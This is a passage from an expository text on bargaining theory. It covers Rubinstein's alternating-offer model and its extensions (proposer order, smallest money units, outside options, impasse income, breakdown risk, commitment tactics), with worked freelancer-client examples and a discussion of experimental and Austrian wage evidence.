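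Under discounting, the impatient side always keeps something. As the client's share shrinks, he loses less by waiting for it, and eventually he does better to hold out. But a fixed fee of 2 a round costs him as much when he has 3 to gain as when he has 90, so nothing stops his share from falling to zero. To rule this out, Rubinstein assumes in his main result that the more a person is getting, the more compensation they need for a delay.

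If the two sides have the same fixed cost, the prediction no longer holds because the game has many subgame-perfect equilibria. Binmore and colleagues note that when the cost is no more than a third of the surplus, the parties in some of these equilibria refuse one or more offers before they agree, and this delay need not become negligible even when the rounds become very short.

### Who may make offers, and when

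Every result so far assumes that the two sides take turns. Mao considers any order of proposers that both sides know in advance, including orders in which one side makes several offers in a row. Each order has a single equilibrium outcome, and the parties still agree immediately, but the division depends heavily on the order. An extra turn to propose always raises a player's share.

This advantage persists as rounds get shorter. If the freelancer makes two offers for every one of the client's, and both have the same discount factor, her share tends to two thirds instead of a half as the rounds shrink. This agrees with the formula for reply speed, since a client who must hear two offers before making one is in the same position as a client who takes twice as long to answer.

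Mao proves that if the two discount factors add up to 1 or more, as 0.6 and 0.4 just do, every division can be reached by some order of proposers. Someone who could write the rules of the talks could therefore choose the result, and Mao points out that parties do sometimes negotiate about procedure first. The rules give less control when both parties are very impatient. If both had a discount factor of 0.3, no order could give the freelancer more than 30 but less than 70, because she would get at least 70 if she made the first offer and at most 30 if he did.

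Binmore and colleagues defend alternating offers as the procedure used in street markets and bazaars. They leave out procedures in which one side makes all the offers, on the grounds that these give all the power to the proposer and are hardly what people mean by bargaining. That defence is fair for two people in a room, where anyone who refuses a price can name another, but weaker for a firm whose website quotes a price and does not accept counter-offers. The model needs a separate explanation of why the client can make a counter-offer. Where he cannot, we can infer little about the price from discount rates.

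The uniqueness result also requires exactly two players. Ray gives an argument for three or more, in which a player who refuses an offer makes the next one. With three players and a discount factor above 0.5, one player can ask for the whole surplus and get it. The others accept a share of zero because they expect to get nothing if they refuse. If a proposer departs from the expected plan, at least one of the other two is offered no more than half, and that player refuses and takes the whole surplus in the next round. Such threats can support almost any division, including wasteful ones. With two players, the same threat would need a discount factor above 1, so it fails.

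### Very small differences in impatience

Suppose each round of bargaining costs the client a fixed 1.01 and the freelancer a fixed 1.00. If she goes first, she gets the whole 100 because her cost is one cent lower. If their costs were swapped, she would get no more than 1.00. Few people would believe that one cent could matter this much in a real negotiation.

The model behaves better with discounting. If the two rates are 5% and 5.5%, the more patient side gets 52.4, and the split approaches an even one smoothly as the rates converge. But the split depends only on the ratio of the rates, so rates of 0.05% and 0.2% a year give the same 80/20 split as 5% and 20%. Even at the higher rates, a one-day delay of the full 100 costs the freelancer about 1.4 cents and the client about 5.5 cents. It is hard to believe that a difference of four cents a day moves 30 from the client to the freelancer.

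One reply is that interest is only a small part of impatience. A client who loses customers every day until the work is finished may lose several per cent of his gain each day, and a month's delay could ruin him. When delay does that much harm, it is reasonable to expect it to affect the price, and even a rough comparison of the two sides' impatience can be informative. I don't think this reply justifies applying the model to a short haggle between two people with money in the bank, because another minute's delay matters very little to either of them. The model still gives a definite answer in that case, based on differences that neither person would notice.

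### Whole cents

*Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) made this worry precise. Rubinstein assumes that the parties can divide the surplus as finely as they like, but money has a smallest unit, such as the cent.

Suppose the 100 is in dollars, both sides discount at 10% a year, and a round takes an hour. Suppose also that both expect her always to ask for 70 and him always to ask for 30. In Rubinstein's model, this is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Waiting an hour for 30 dollars costs him about 0.03 cents, so he would agree if she asked for 0.02 cents more, and she would have a reason to ask. With real money, the smallest increase she can ask for is one cent, about thirty times what the wait costs him. He would therefore refuse 29.99 and wait an hour for his 30. His refusal is credible, and 70/30 is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

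The same reasoning supports every other division of the 100, including one that gives her everything. It works whenever delaying the whole surplus by one round costs less than a cent. Van Damme and colleagues calculate that, at 10% a year, this is true of any surplus up to $36.50 if a round takes a day, $876 if it takes an hour and $52,576 if it takes a minute. Under the same condition, the parties may also agree on almost any division after any number of rounds without agreement.

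In Rubinstein's version, a last round matters less the further away it is, as the first table showed. But when offers must be in whole cents and rounds are short, the side that makes the last offer gets nearly everything, however far off the last round is. In the last round it can keep all but a cent. One round earlier it will refuse anything less, since waiting costs it under a cent, and the same argument applies in every earlier round.

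Van Damme and colleagues call Rubinstein's model an "imbalanced idealization" because it includes the tiny influence of a minute's interest but leaves out that of a cent, which is about the same size and works against it. They presume that neither affects how people behave in real negotiations, and they think a model should include both or neither.

Binmore and colleagues accept the mathematics but reply that the outcome is indeterminate if bargainers distinguish small differences in patience more sharply than small differences in money. They judge that the reverse is usually true, which would make perfectly divisible money the better approximation. They give no evidence for this, though it seems plausible that people have a clearer sense of a dollar than of a discount factor of 0.9999.

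The objection is also weaker when the surplus is large or the rounds are long. Van Damme and colleagues themselves prove that, for a fixed length of round, all the equilibria converge on Rubinstein's as the money unit shrinks. The gap between a player's best and worst equilibrium shares is less than the money unit divided by 1 − δ, which is $36.50 at 10% a year and one offer a day. That limit is under 0.4% of a $10,000 surplus, so the model's prediction nearly holds, but it is more than a third of a $100 surplus. With an offer every minute, the model no longer predicts how even a $50,000 surplus is divided.

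This creates a difficulty for the theory's neatest results. The formulas r₂/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂Δ₂/(r₁Δ₁ + r₂Δ₂) describe the limit as offers become very frequent, but for modest sums that is when restricting offers to whole cents makes any division possible. The formulas are most reliable when the amounts are large and a refusal delays agreement by days, as in a wage dispute or a company takeover. The first-mover advantage is already small in those cases, as the table of round lengths showed, so the formulas are good approximations even without very frequent offers.

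### Knowing how patient the other side is

The proof also assumes that each side knows the other's discount rate, and knows that the other knows its own. Suppose the freelancer's rate is 5% and the client's is either 5% or 20%. If she knew which, she would ask for about 50 in the first case and about 80 in the second. If she does not know, a client with a rate of 20% would save 30 by convincing her that he is in no hurry, so she should ignore what he says. A patient client might convince her by letting time pass, since delay hurts him less than it would an impatient one.

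Theorists have extended the model to this situation by letting the second player be one of two types. They can usually still obtain a single prediction, but only by restricting what the players may infer from unexpected offers, and the prediction then depends on the first player's initial beliefs. Predicting the price would therefore require knowing those beliefs as well as both discount rates.

A similar problem arises when the parties do not know each other's reservation values. *Strategic delay in bargaining* analyses an alternating-offer model in which the time between offers is not fixed and the traders learn about each other from how long each is willing to wait. A seller who would accept a low price expects a large gain from the deal, so she loses more by waiting than a seller whose lowest price is high. If the freelancer would take no less than 280, she can show this by holding out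 longer than would be worthwhile for a freelancer who would take 200.

The assumption that each side knows how patient the other is holds better in some disputes than in others. Unions can often see how much stock a firm has in its warehouse, and firms can estimate how long a strike fund will last. The model is harder to defend when strangers have to guess each other's patience. It still explains why each side tries to look unhurried, but the exact split it predicts is only as accurate as the guesses. The assumption that people discount at a constant rate is less of a problem. Many people mind a delay that starts today more than the same delay next month, but if both sides are like this and foresee it in themselves, the model still has one equilibrium and they still agree at once.

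## Outside options, income during a dispute, and the risk of breakdown

In Rubinstein's model, the freelancer and the client both get nothing if they never agree. Most real bargainers have something to fall back on, and in everyday speech people call all of it "alternatives".

Suppose the surplus is 100 and the freelancer's alternative is worth 30 to her. The alternative might be an outside option, such as the other client's offer of 230, or impasse income, such as the fees from her maintenance contract. It might also be what she would have if the client's board cancelled the project and ended the talks against both sides' wishes. If both sides are equally patient, she gets 50 with the outside option and 65 in the other two cases.

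### An offer from someone else

If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 and neither has an alternative, whoever proposes gets 52.6 and the other side gets 47.4. Now suppose the freelancer has the other client's offer of 230 and can leave to take it immediately after refusing a proposal.

When the client proposes, she can accept, leave and take 30 from the other client, or refuse and make her own proposal a round later. Her own proposal would get her 52.6, which is worth 47.4 today. Leaving would give her 17.4 less than waiting, so the client can ignore any warning that she will go. He offers her 47.4, the same amount he would offer if the other client did not exist.

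To see when an outside option does matter, let e be its value to her. As before, x is what she keeps when she proposes and y is what he keeps when he proposes, now out of 100. Then

100 − x = δy and 100 − y = the larger of δx and e.

As long as e is smaller than δx, these are Rubinstein's equations and the split does not change. But suppose the other client offers 260, so e is 60. She now prefers leaving to waiting, so the client has to offer her 60 and keeps 40. When she proposes, he compares her offer with getting 40 a round later, which is worth 36 to him, so she can keep 64. As the rounds get shorter, her 64 falls towards 60, and the price settles at 260 whoever goes first.

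She cannot use the better offer to get more than it is worth, because once the client has matched it, she gains nothing by leaving. If she refused his 60 and got 64 a round later, that would be worth only 57.6 to her today.

Economists call this the *outside option principle*. An outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than its holder would get without it, and then the holder gets exactly its value. The same is true for the client. If he knew an equally good contractor who would charge 270, he would gain 30 by switching, which is less than he already expects from the freelancer. If the freelancer's outside option were worth 60 and the client's 45, no price would satisfy both, and they would do better to part.

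The outside option principle and Nash's formula differ on how much a better alternative helps her. If her outside option were her disagreement payoff in Nash's formula, each increase of 10 would raise her share by 5. Under the principle, improving the option from 0 to 45 doesn't change her share, and improving it from 60 to 70 raises her share by the full 10.

### When a threat to leave is believable

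A threat to leave, like any other threat, is believable only if carrying it out would be worthwhile when the time comes. Binmore (1988) points out in *Social Contract II* that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one. If the client offers the freelancer 250, she can credibly threaten to leave for an outside offer of 260 but not for one of 230.

When she can leave also matters. In the model above, she has to hear the client's proposal before she can go, so he has a last chance to keep her. Binmore and colleagues think this describes face-to-face bargaining, but they report that Avner Shaked reached a different result for markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone. In those markets, a player can leave as soon as the other side refuses an offer, and so can present the offer as final.

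Suppose the freelancer's outside option is worth 45 and she can hang up as soon as the client says no. If she stays on the line, she expects him to offer 47.4 a round later, worth 42.6 today, so she would rather hang up. He would then get nothing by refusing, so she can ask for almost the whole 100. But if she can get that much, staying is worth far more than 45 and she has no reason to hang up. Whether he believes her threat to hang up depends on what both of them expect to happen if she stays. Shaked found that such a threat is believed in some equilibria but not in others.

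The principle may also depend on how theorists model bargaining. Binmore and colleagues call it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, though their model is not strictly comparable.

An outside option can hurt the person who has it. In Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a seller does not know how much the buyer values the good, and a buyer who values it little can show this by replying slowly. If the seller can end the talks and sell on the spot market, slow replies become a less useful signal. High-value buyers then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

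### Income while the talks last

Suppose now that the freelancer has no other offer, but her maintenance contract pays her 3 for every round without a deal. At a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 3 every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, today.

If she refuses the client's proposal, she gets 3 now and x a round later. The equations become

100 − x = 0.9y and 100 − y = 3 + 0.9x.

She gets 66.8 of the 100 if she proposes first and 63.2 if he does. Both figures approach 65 as the rounds get shorter, provided the total value of her income during the dispute stays at 30. In that limit, she gets the 30 plus half of the remaining 70, as she would under Nash's rule with a disagreement payoff of 30.

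The client cannot dismiss this income as he could the other client's offer of 230, because she receives it automatically whenever they fail to agree. She would have to give up the deal to take that offer.

Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, analyse bargaining when each side has an income during the dispute. The surplus in their model arrives every period, like a firm's output, but the formula for the split is the same. They point out that a player's income matters only in rounds when that player is responding to an offer. The maintenance contract would not help the freelancer if it paid only in rounds when the client had refused her offer. In those rounds the client chooses between accepting and waiting, and her income does not affect what waiting is worth to him.

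In a wage dispute, the relevant incomes are those the workers and the firm receive during a strike. Suppose a worker produces 1,000 a week, strike pay is 200 a week, and the firm can still earn 100 a week per worker by selling its stock. If both sides are equally patient, the wage should be 200 plus half of the remaining 700, or 550. A job at another firm paying 500 would not change this, because 550 is more. Binmore and colleagues note that economists who model wages commonly use what each side would get by leaving as the disagreement point. If the firm would earn nothing without the worker, that method gives a wage of 500 plus half of the remaining 500, or 750.

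### Talks that may collapse

The risk that talks will break down is another reason to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky also solved a version of the alternating-offer game in which neither side minds delay, but after every refusal there is a chance that the talks end for good, as they might if a rival bought the client's firm.

Suppose the talks have a 10% chance of collapsing after each refusal, and the freelancer would get 30 if they did. If she refuses a proposal, she has a one-in-ten chance of the 30, worth 3 on average, and a nine-in-ten chance of making her own proposal. The equations are therefore the same as for an income of 3 a round. She gets 66.8 if she proposes first and 63.2 if the client does, and both figures approach 65 as the chance of collapse shrinks. Her 30 affects the agreement because the talks can collapse without either of them choosing it.

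This table gives the splits when offers are frequent and both sides are equally patient or, in the breakdown case, indifferent to risk.

| What the freelancer has | Her share | Client's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Outside option worth 30 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Outside option worth 60 | 60 | 40 | 260 |
| Impasse income worth 30 | 65 | 35 | 265 |
| 30 after a breakdown | 65 | 35 | 265 |
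| Impasse income worth 60, or 60 after a breakdown | 80 | 20 | 280 |

### Why frequent offers lead to Nash's split

The 65 is also the result of Nash's formula, although neither bargainer is trying to maximise a product. This is because the product of the two bargainers' gains is the same, about 1,222, under both proposals in the breakdown game. When the freelancer proposes, she gains 36.8 over her breakdown payoff of 30 and the client gains 33.2. When the client proposes, the gains are reversed.

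For any breakdown risk p, the product of the two players' gains is the same whether she or he proposes. The responder accepts an offer that is just as good as refusing, and refusing gives a 1 − p chance of the gain from proposing next. Going from her proposal to his therefore multiplies her gain by 1 − p and divides his by 1 − p.

Two different deals with the same product of the two sides' gains must lie on opposite sides of the deal that maximises that product. As the risk of breakdown, p, gets smaller, the two sides' proposals move closer together, so both must approach that deal. The argument also works if one side is risk-averse, provided gains are measured in utility.

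When impatience drives the parties to agree, the same reasoning applies with δ in place of 1 − p. If the discount rates differ, the product of her gain to the power 1/r₁ and his gain to the power 1/r₂ stays constant. This gives the freelancer a bargaining weight of r₂/(r₁ + r₂), as in the last section.

The 1986 paper therefore recommends choosing the utilities and disagreement point in Nash's formula according to why the parties settle. If they settle because they dislike delay, the utilities should describe their attitudes to time, and the disagreement point is what they would receive during an endless impasse. If they settle because they fear a breakdown, the utilities should describe their attitudes to risk, and the disagreement point is what each would have after the breakdown. In either case, an outside option only sets a minimum for its holder's share and does not belong in the disagreement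 point.

### Delay and breakdown together

In most negotiations, both delay and the risk of collapse matter. Binmore and colleagues give a rule for combining them, which is to use as the disagreement point what each side would expect if both kept refusing for ever. If talks collapse at a rate λ per week, a side with a discount rate r that would have b afterwards has a disagreement payoff of

λb/(λ + r),

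and its bargaining weight is proportional to 1/(λ + r).

Suppose both sides discount at 5% a week and the freelancer would have 30 after a collapse. Her share depends on how likely a collapse is:

| Rate of collapse per week | Her disagreement payoff | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.7 | 51.4 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 57.5 |
| 45% | 27.0 | 63.5 |

The other client's offer of 230 can therefore affect her price even though she would not walk out to take it. She would take it if the talks collapsed, and the more likely a collapse is, the more the offer raises her price. An observer needs to know that likelihood to judge how much an alternative is worth in the bargaining.

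A high risk of collapse also makes patience less important. Suppose neither side has an alternative, and the freelancer discounts at 5% a week and the client at 20%. The freelancer gets 80 with no risk of collapse, but only 56.5 when the rate of collapse is 45% a week, because both sides are then mainly worried about losing the deal and are equally exposed to that risk.

In these models the risk comes from outside, but bargainers often cause a breakdown themselves by pushing too hard. Rasmusen proposes a model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises both its share and the chance of breakdown. The side with the larger share loses more if the talks fail, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes the split towards 50/50. Suppose, for example, that each side's share is proportional to its toughness and the chance of breakdown is the sum of the two toughness levels.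 Each side's best choice is then a toughness of 0.25. They split the surplus evenly if they agree, but half of all talks fail, so each expects only a quarter of the surplus.

### Laboratory tests

The outside option principle and Nash's formula make such different predictions that an experiment should be able to distinguish them. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two in *An outside option experiment* and report that the principle performed well relative to the conventional use of Nash's formula.

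A result like this is most convincing when the outside option is worth more than half the surplus. If the freelancer's option is worth 30 and the price stays at 250, the client may have seen that she would not leave, but both may simply have thought an even split was fair. If her option is worth 60, the principle predicts that she gets 60, Nash's formula predicts 80, and a client who insisted on an even split would lose the deal.

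Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied four things in a single design: the discount factors, the outside options, the chance that talks would end and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. But behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference, so the theory was better at explaining how changes affect demands than at predicting the demands themselves.

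People exploit a strong bargaining position less than theory predicts, which Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) describe as a recurring puzzle in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* One possible reason is that people are reluctant to use an advantage they did nothing to deserve. In most experiments, the experimenter assigns the disagreement payoffs, but Anbarci and Feltovich had participants earn theirs.

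### Unemployment benefits and wages in Austria

Many models of the labour market assume that workers and firms split the gain from a job by Nash's formula, with unemployment as the worker's disagreement point. Higher unemployment benefits should then raise the wages of people who have jobs. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, using four Austrian reforms from 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised benefits for workers in some earnings bands but not in others, by as much as 28% in 1985. They compared the wage growth of the two groups in administrative records.

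Austria suits the test because workers who quit can also claim benefits after a four-week wait. In the United States, people who quit are formally ineligible, so higher benefits would do little for a worker who threatened to leave.

To see what Nash's formula predicts, let β be the worker's bargaining weight. The wage is β times what the worker produces plus 1 − β times the value of being out of work. Jäger and colleagues set β at 0.1, because earlier studies found that workers get about 10 cents of each extra dollar their firm produces per worker. They also estimated that workers who leave a job spend about 10% of the following years on benefits. Most of the rest they spend in new jobs, where higher benefits should raise their wages too. If s is the rise in the wage for each extra dollar of benefits, then

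s = 0.9 × (0.104 + 0.896s),

which gives s = 0.48. The prediction falls to 0.24 if some of the time out of work is without benefits.

The actual response was less than one cent per dollar, and the researchers could rule out a response above three cents in their preferred specification. Nash's formula could match this only if workers had nearly all the bargaining power, which contradicts the evidence that they receive little of their firm's gains.

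Jäger and colleagues checked several other explanations. The result was the same for low-paid workers, for workers likely to be unemployed for a long time, and for new hires, whose wages employers can set afresh. Survey evidence suggests that Austrian employees know what benefits they would get. Collective agreements cover about 95% of workers, but the agreements set only minimum wages, and average pay in manufacturing was more than 20% above those minimums.

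The outside option principle offers a natural explanation. A worker who disagrees with an employer about pay can stay and keep arguing, and a threat to quit and become unemployed is not believable if the job is better. Jäger and colleagues mention a model of this kind by Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom, in which the alternative to agreement is more bargaining. Unemployment then matters only if the talks break down, so we would expect a near-zero effect if breakdowns are rare.

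Other explanations are possible. Workers might bargain using offers from other employers instead of unemployment, but this fits less well with the results for people hired out of unemployment, who have no such offers and whose wages also hardly moved. Some employers may simply post a wage and not bargain, although the researchers note that models of this kind can also predict a large wage response. The study is strong evidence against using unemployment as the disagreement point in Nash's formula, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

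### When the dispute itself involves choices

So far, each side's income during the dispute has been fixed. But a union that rejects an offer must also decide whether to strike or keep working at the old wage. Busch and Wen credit Fernandez and Glazer (1991) and Haller and Holden (1990) with separating the decision to strike from the decision to reject an offer. The bargaining then has many subgame-perfect equilibria, and in some of them the union strikes before the parties agree, even though both sides know everything about each other.

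Suppose a worker produces 100 a week and the old wage is 40. If everyone expects the union never to strike, the firm has no reason to offer more than 40, so the wage stays at 40. Suppose instead that the union plans to strike whenever the firm refuses its proposal, but to keep working whenever the union refuses the firm's proposal. The firm then earns nothing after it refuses a proposal, while the union still gets 40 after it refuses one. When offers are frequent, the wage is about 70.

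The strike costs the union 40 a week, so the firm might doubt that the union would go through with it. But if the union failed to strike when it was supposed to, both sides would conclude that it never would, and the wage would be 40 from then on. A patient union will give up a round's pay to avoid this.

The same logic can keep a strike going. Suppose both sides discount at 5% a week. In one equilibrium, they sit through a five-week strike and then agree on a wage of 60. Allowing for the delay, this is worth 46.7 a week to the union and 31.2 to the firm. Both would be better off signing at 60 on the first day. But if either side tries to settle early, both switch to the equilibrium that is worst for that side. The union would then get 40, or the firm about 30, so each prefers to wait.

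In Rubinstein's game, such punishments are impossible. If someone accepts an offer, the game ends and nobody can punish them, and if they refuse, only time passes. In the wage dispute, however, how the union behaves after a refusal can depend on what the firm has done before.

Busch and Wen give an example that we can picture as two firms negotiating a merger worth 100 a week while they continue to trade with each other. Until they merge, each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. They earn 40 each if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses 20 and the other gets 60. A firm whose offer was rejected can be willing to lose 20 that week, because the other can repay the 20 in its next offer and still be 40 better off. When both are patient, almost any split between 30/70 and 70/30 is possible. They might also never merge and keep cooperating at 40 each,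 which wastes 20 a week.

In a second example, a firm that takes advantage of the other gains 90 and the other loses 110, so the gain is now too small to repay the loss. Mutual cooperation doesn't last either, because each firm would get 50 more by cheating, which exceeds the 40 that the other firm earns from its cooperation. Neither firm cooperates during the dispute, the only equilibrium is Rubinstein's, and they merge at once on nearly equal terms. So a dispute between fully informed parties can drag on only if at least one side gains more from the other's restraint than the other loses by it.

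## Commitment as tying one's own hands

So far, the other side has believed a threat only if the bargainer making it would gain by carrying it out when the time came. Schelling studied bargainers who gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose later. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the 1960 book that reprints his essay on bargaining, he claims that weakness is often strength, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

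Schelling's main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, he won't believe that $16,000 is the limit. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could make the limit real by moving the business, but then the house would be worth less to him and he would be no better off. Instead, he bets someone $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather not buy. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The forfeit has to be large enough, because if it were only $3,000, the seller could hold out for just under $17,000.

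A buyer's bet that he will not pay more than a certain price helps him only if he cannot get out of it, the seller can see it, and the seller has not already bound himself to a higher price. To show why it matters who goes first, Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Whoever first names a price with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If the two bargain by letter, they may commit to incompatible prices before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale, although both would have gained from one. Someone who cannot receive letters has an advantage, because he cannot learn of the other's commitment and be deterred from making his own. If only some people believe that the oath binds them, they do better than everyone else, because only they can make a final offer.

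### One final offer

Suppose the freelancer can name one price and then become unreachable, so that the client must accept it or go without the work. He gains something at any price below 300, so she asks for 299 and gets 99 of the 100 in surplus.

The client's patience has no effect on this result because he has no later round to wait for. Suppose his discount factor is 0.99 and hers is 0.1, so that he is far more patient than she is. In Rubinstein's game she would get about 1 of the 100 even if she made the first offer, but with a final offer she still gets 99.

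A seller making a take-it-or-leave-it offer has to be able to refuse any further concessions and to leave unless the client accepts. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, calls these a commitment threat and an exit threat. If she refused to lower her price but did not leave, a patient client could wait to see whether she gave in.

The client can still hire someone else when the contractor makes a final offer. If an equally good competitor would charge 270, the contractor cannot get more than 270, even though this outside option made no difference when she and the client could exchange offers.

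The argument also assumes that the seller would rather gain 1 than nothing. Schelling makes an exception for a seller angry enough to refuse out of spite, and people in experiments often refuse very small shares.

### Nash's binding threats

Neither side in Nash's demand game can retreat from its demand. The full version of his 1953 model adds an earlier stage in which each side chooses a threat that it must carry out if the two sides fail to agree. Nash assumed that an umpire would enforce the threats.

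Suppose the freelancer threatens to work for the client's main competitor if the talks fail. She would lose 10 on that job, and the client would lose 40 in sales. The disagreement payoffs become −10 and −40, so her share under Nash's solution is 50 + (−10 + 40)/2, or 65. The client might threaten to undercut her with her regular customers, which would cost him 5 and her 25. If both make their threats, the disagreement payoffs are −35 and −45, and she gets 55. Each side looks for the threat that maximizes the other's loss minus its own.

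Neither threat would be believable without the umpire. Once the talks had failed, she would gain nothing by taking a job at a loss. Nash's model gives the value of a binding threat but doesn't cover how anyone could make one binding.

### Commitments that may fail

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models commitment without an umpire. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each side decides whether to back down. Backing down has a cost, which each side learns only after making its demand and which the other side never learns. If both costs are high, neither side backs down and there is no deal.

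A simplified version shows why rational people would take this risk. Suppose each side has a probability q of being unable to back down from its demand. If only one side is free to back down, it accepts the other's terms. If both are free, they split the surplus evenly.

Suppose both plan to demand 50, and the freelancer considers demanding 100 instead. She gains 50 if she cannot back down and the client can, and she loses 50 if neither can. Otherwise she still gets 50. Raising her demand therefore changes her expected gain by

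50q(1 − q) − 50q²,

which is positive when q is less than a half. At a q of 0.3 she expects 56 by demanding everything, and at a q of 0.7 she expects only 36.

When q is 0.3, both sides do best to demand everything. They then fail to agree in 9% of cases, and each expects 45.5, less than if both had asked for 50. But a side that asked for 50 while the other demanded everything would expect only 35. Other divisions would not prevent these demands, because any division leaves at least one side with 50 or less, and that side has at least as much reason to demand everything.

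Surprisingly, disagreement is less likely when commitments are more reliable, which is similar to Crawford's general result. Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, because people who think their demands probably won't bind them can risk making reckless ones.

### Paying to back down

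Crawford's bargainers do not know in advance what backing down from a demand will cost. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, assumes that both sides know both costs, and that the cost grows with the size of the concession. If their demands are incompatible, they compromise according to the Nash bargaining solution, taking these costs into account.

In the simplest case, each side loses a fixed amount for every unit it concedes. Let k₁ be that amount for the freelancer and k₂ the amount for the client. If she demands 70 and settles for 60, she loses 10k₁ as well as the 10 she gave up. The model has one equilibrium, in which her share of the 100 is

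100 × (1 + k₁)/(2 + k₁ + k₂).

Suppose she has announced her demand to all her other customers, and each unit she concedes will cost her one unit in lower fees from them. The client can back down at no cost. Then k₁ is 1, k₂ is 0, and she gets 66.7, at a price of about 267. If k₁ were 9, she would get 90.9. She never pays the cost, because the demands are compatible and neither side has to back down.

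She stops at 66.7 because demanding more would leave her with less. If the client asks for the other 33.3 and she raises her demand to 70, Nash's rule gives her 67.5. She then has to concede 2.5 and loses another 2.5 as a penalty for conceding, which leaves her with 65. An even split would not last either. If both were demanding 50, she could ask for 60, and the client would give way completely because he faces no penalty for retreating.

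If both sides lose one unit for each unit conceded, they again split the surplus evenly. A bargainer gains by making retreat harder for herself than for the other side, but both may take costly steps to do so that cancel each other out. As the cost of retreating becomes very large for both sides, neither can realistically retreat and the game turns into Nash's demand game. The formula then tends to k₁/(k₁ + k₂), which selects one of that game's many equilibria.

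In *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, Dutta (2012) replaces Nash's rule with a single choice after the two sides' demands clash. Each side must either stick to its demand or accept the other's terms and incur a cost for backing down. If both back down, they settle halfway between their demands and both incur the cost. If both lose one unit per unit conceded, any split between 33.3 and 66.7 can be an equilibrium. The range narrows when both costs are higher.

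The more extreme splits fail because a greedy demand makes it easier for the other side to commit. Suppose the freelancer demands 80, and the client demands 50 instead of the remaining 20. The demands now exceed the surplus by 30, and backing down would cost either side that amount. He would get only 20 by accepting her terms, so he prefers no deal. She would get 50 by accepting his, so she gives in. If she had demanded only 60, he could not have forced her to give in, because any demand high enough to make him stand firm would also make her stand firm. It is therefore in a bargainer's own interest to leave the other side enough that conceding is better than no deal.

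In these models nobody ever has to back down, but that may change over longer talks. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds that in some equilibria the two sides begin with incompatible demands, and agreement is delayed until one side makes a costly concession.

### When both sides try to commit

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a 2008 paper on conflict in bargaining. They assume that the parties can try to commit only before the talks, that an attempt may fail, that a successful commitment is irreversible, and that each attempt has a small cost. Under these assumptions, each side tries to commit to taking the whole surplus, as Miettinen and Perea (2015) explain in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*.

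The small cost matters because it removes the peaceful outcome that reliable commitments made possible in Crawford's kind of game. Suppose an attempt to commit succeeds with probability 0.9, and the freelancer and the client each plan to commit to 50. The client would get 50 from her whether or not he committed, so he saves the cost by not committing. She then no longer risks a clash, so she tries to commit to 100. He now expects only 5, so he tries to commit to 100 too, which raises his expected gain to 9.5. Each would keep trying even if the other stopped, and they fail to reach a deal 81% of the time.

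Few real negotiations fail that often. The result depends on commitments being irreversible, even when both sides can see that the commitments conflict. Dutta also cites work by Duozhe Li suggesting that the inefficiency may depend on whether the parties choose their demands and commitment attempts simultaneously or in sequence.

Ellingsen and Miettinen's later model, *Tough Negotiations* (2014), lets commitments wear off at random. Both sides still commit to incompatible positions, then wait until one side's commitment fails and it accepts the other's terms. This delay is more plausible than a permanent impasse, and it could explain some strikes between parties who know everything about each other.

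### Commitments that last one round

Miettinen and Perea return to alternating offers. Before each round, both sides can publicly rule out accepting less than a certain share in that round. Committing has a small cost that increases with the share. If they do not agree, the commitments lapse and both sides choose new ones.

If there is only one round and the freelancer makes the offer, the client now gets nearly everything, because he can commit to refusing anything under 99 before she names a price. She can then either offer him 99 or lose the job. This reverses the result of a final offer without commitment. She gains nothing by committing herself, since she already chooses the offer.

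With many rounds, she can refuse to meet his demand and wait until it is his turn to propose and hers to commit. Let b be what the side that receives the offer gets. The client has to leave her as much as waiting is worth to her, which is δb, so

b = 100 − δb, which gives b = 100/(1 + δ).

At a discount factor of 0.9, the responder gets 52.6 and the proposer 47.4. These are Rubinstein's shares with the roles reversed, so the side that moves second now has the advantage.

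They agree at once because a failed round only delays a deal, and because both know whose turn it is to propose. If the freelancer thought the client might make the offer instead, she would want to commit as well, and their commitments could be incompatible.

Patience still decides most of the split. If the freelancer discounts at 5% a year and the client at 20%, and they make an offer every day, the same reasoning gives her within 0.01 of 80 whoever proposes first. A commitment that lasts a day is worth about as much as a day's delay. A commitment can override patience only if it lasts too long for the other side to reasonably wait for it to end.

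### Negotiators with a mandate

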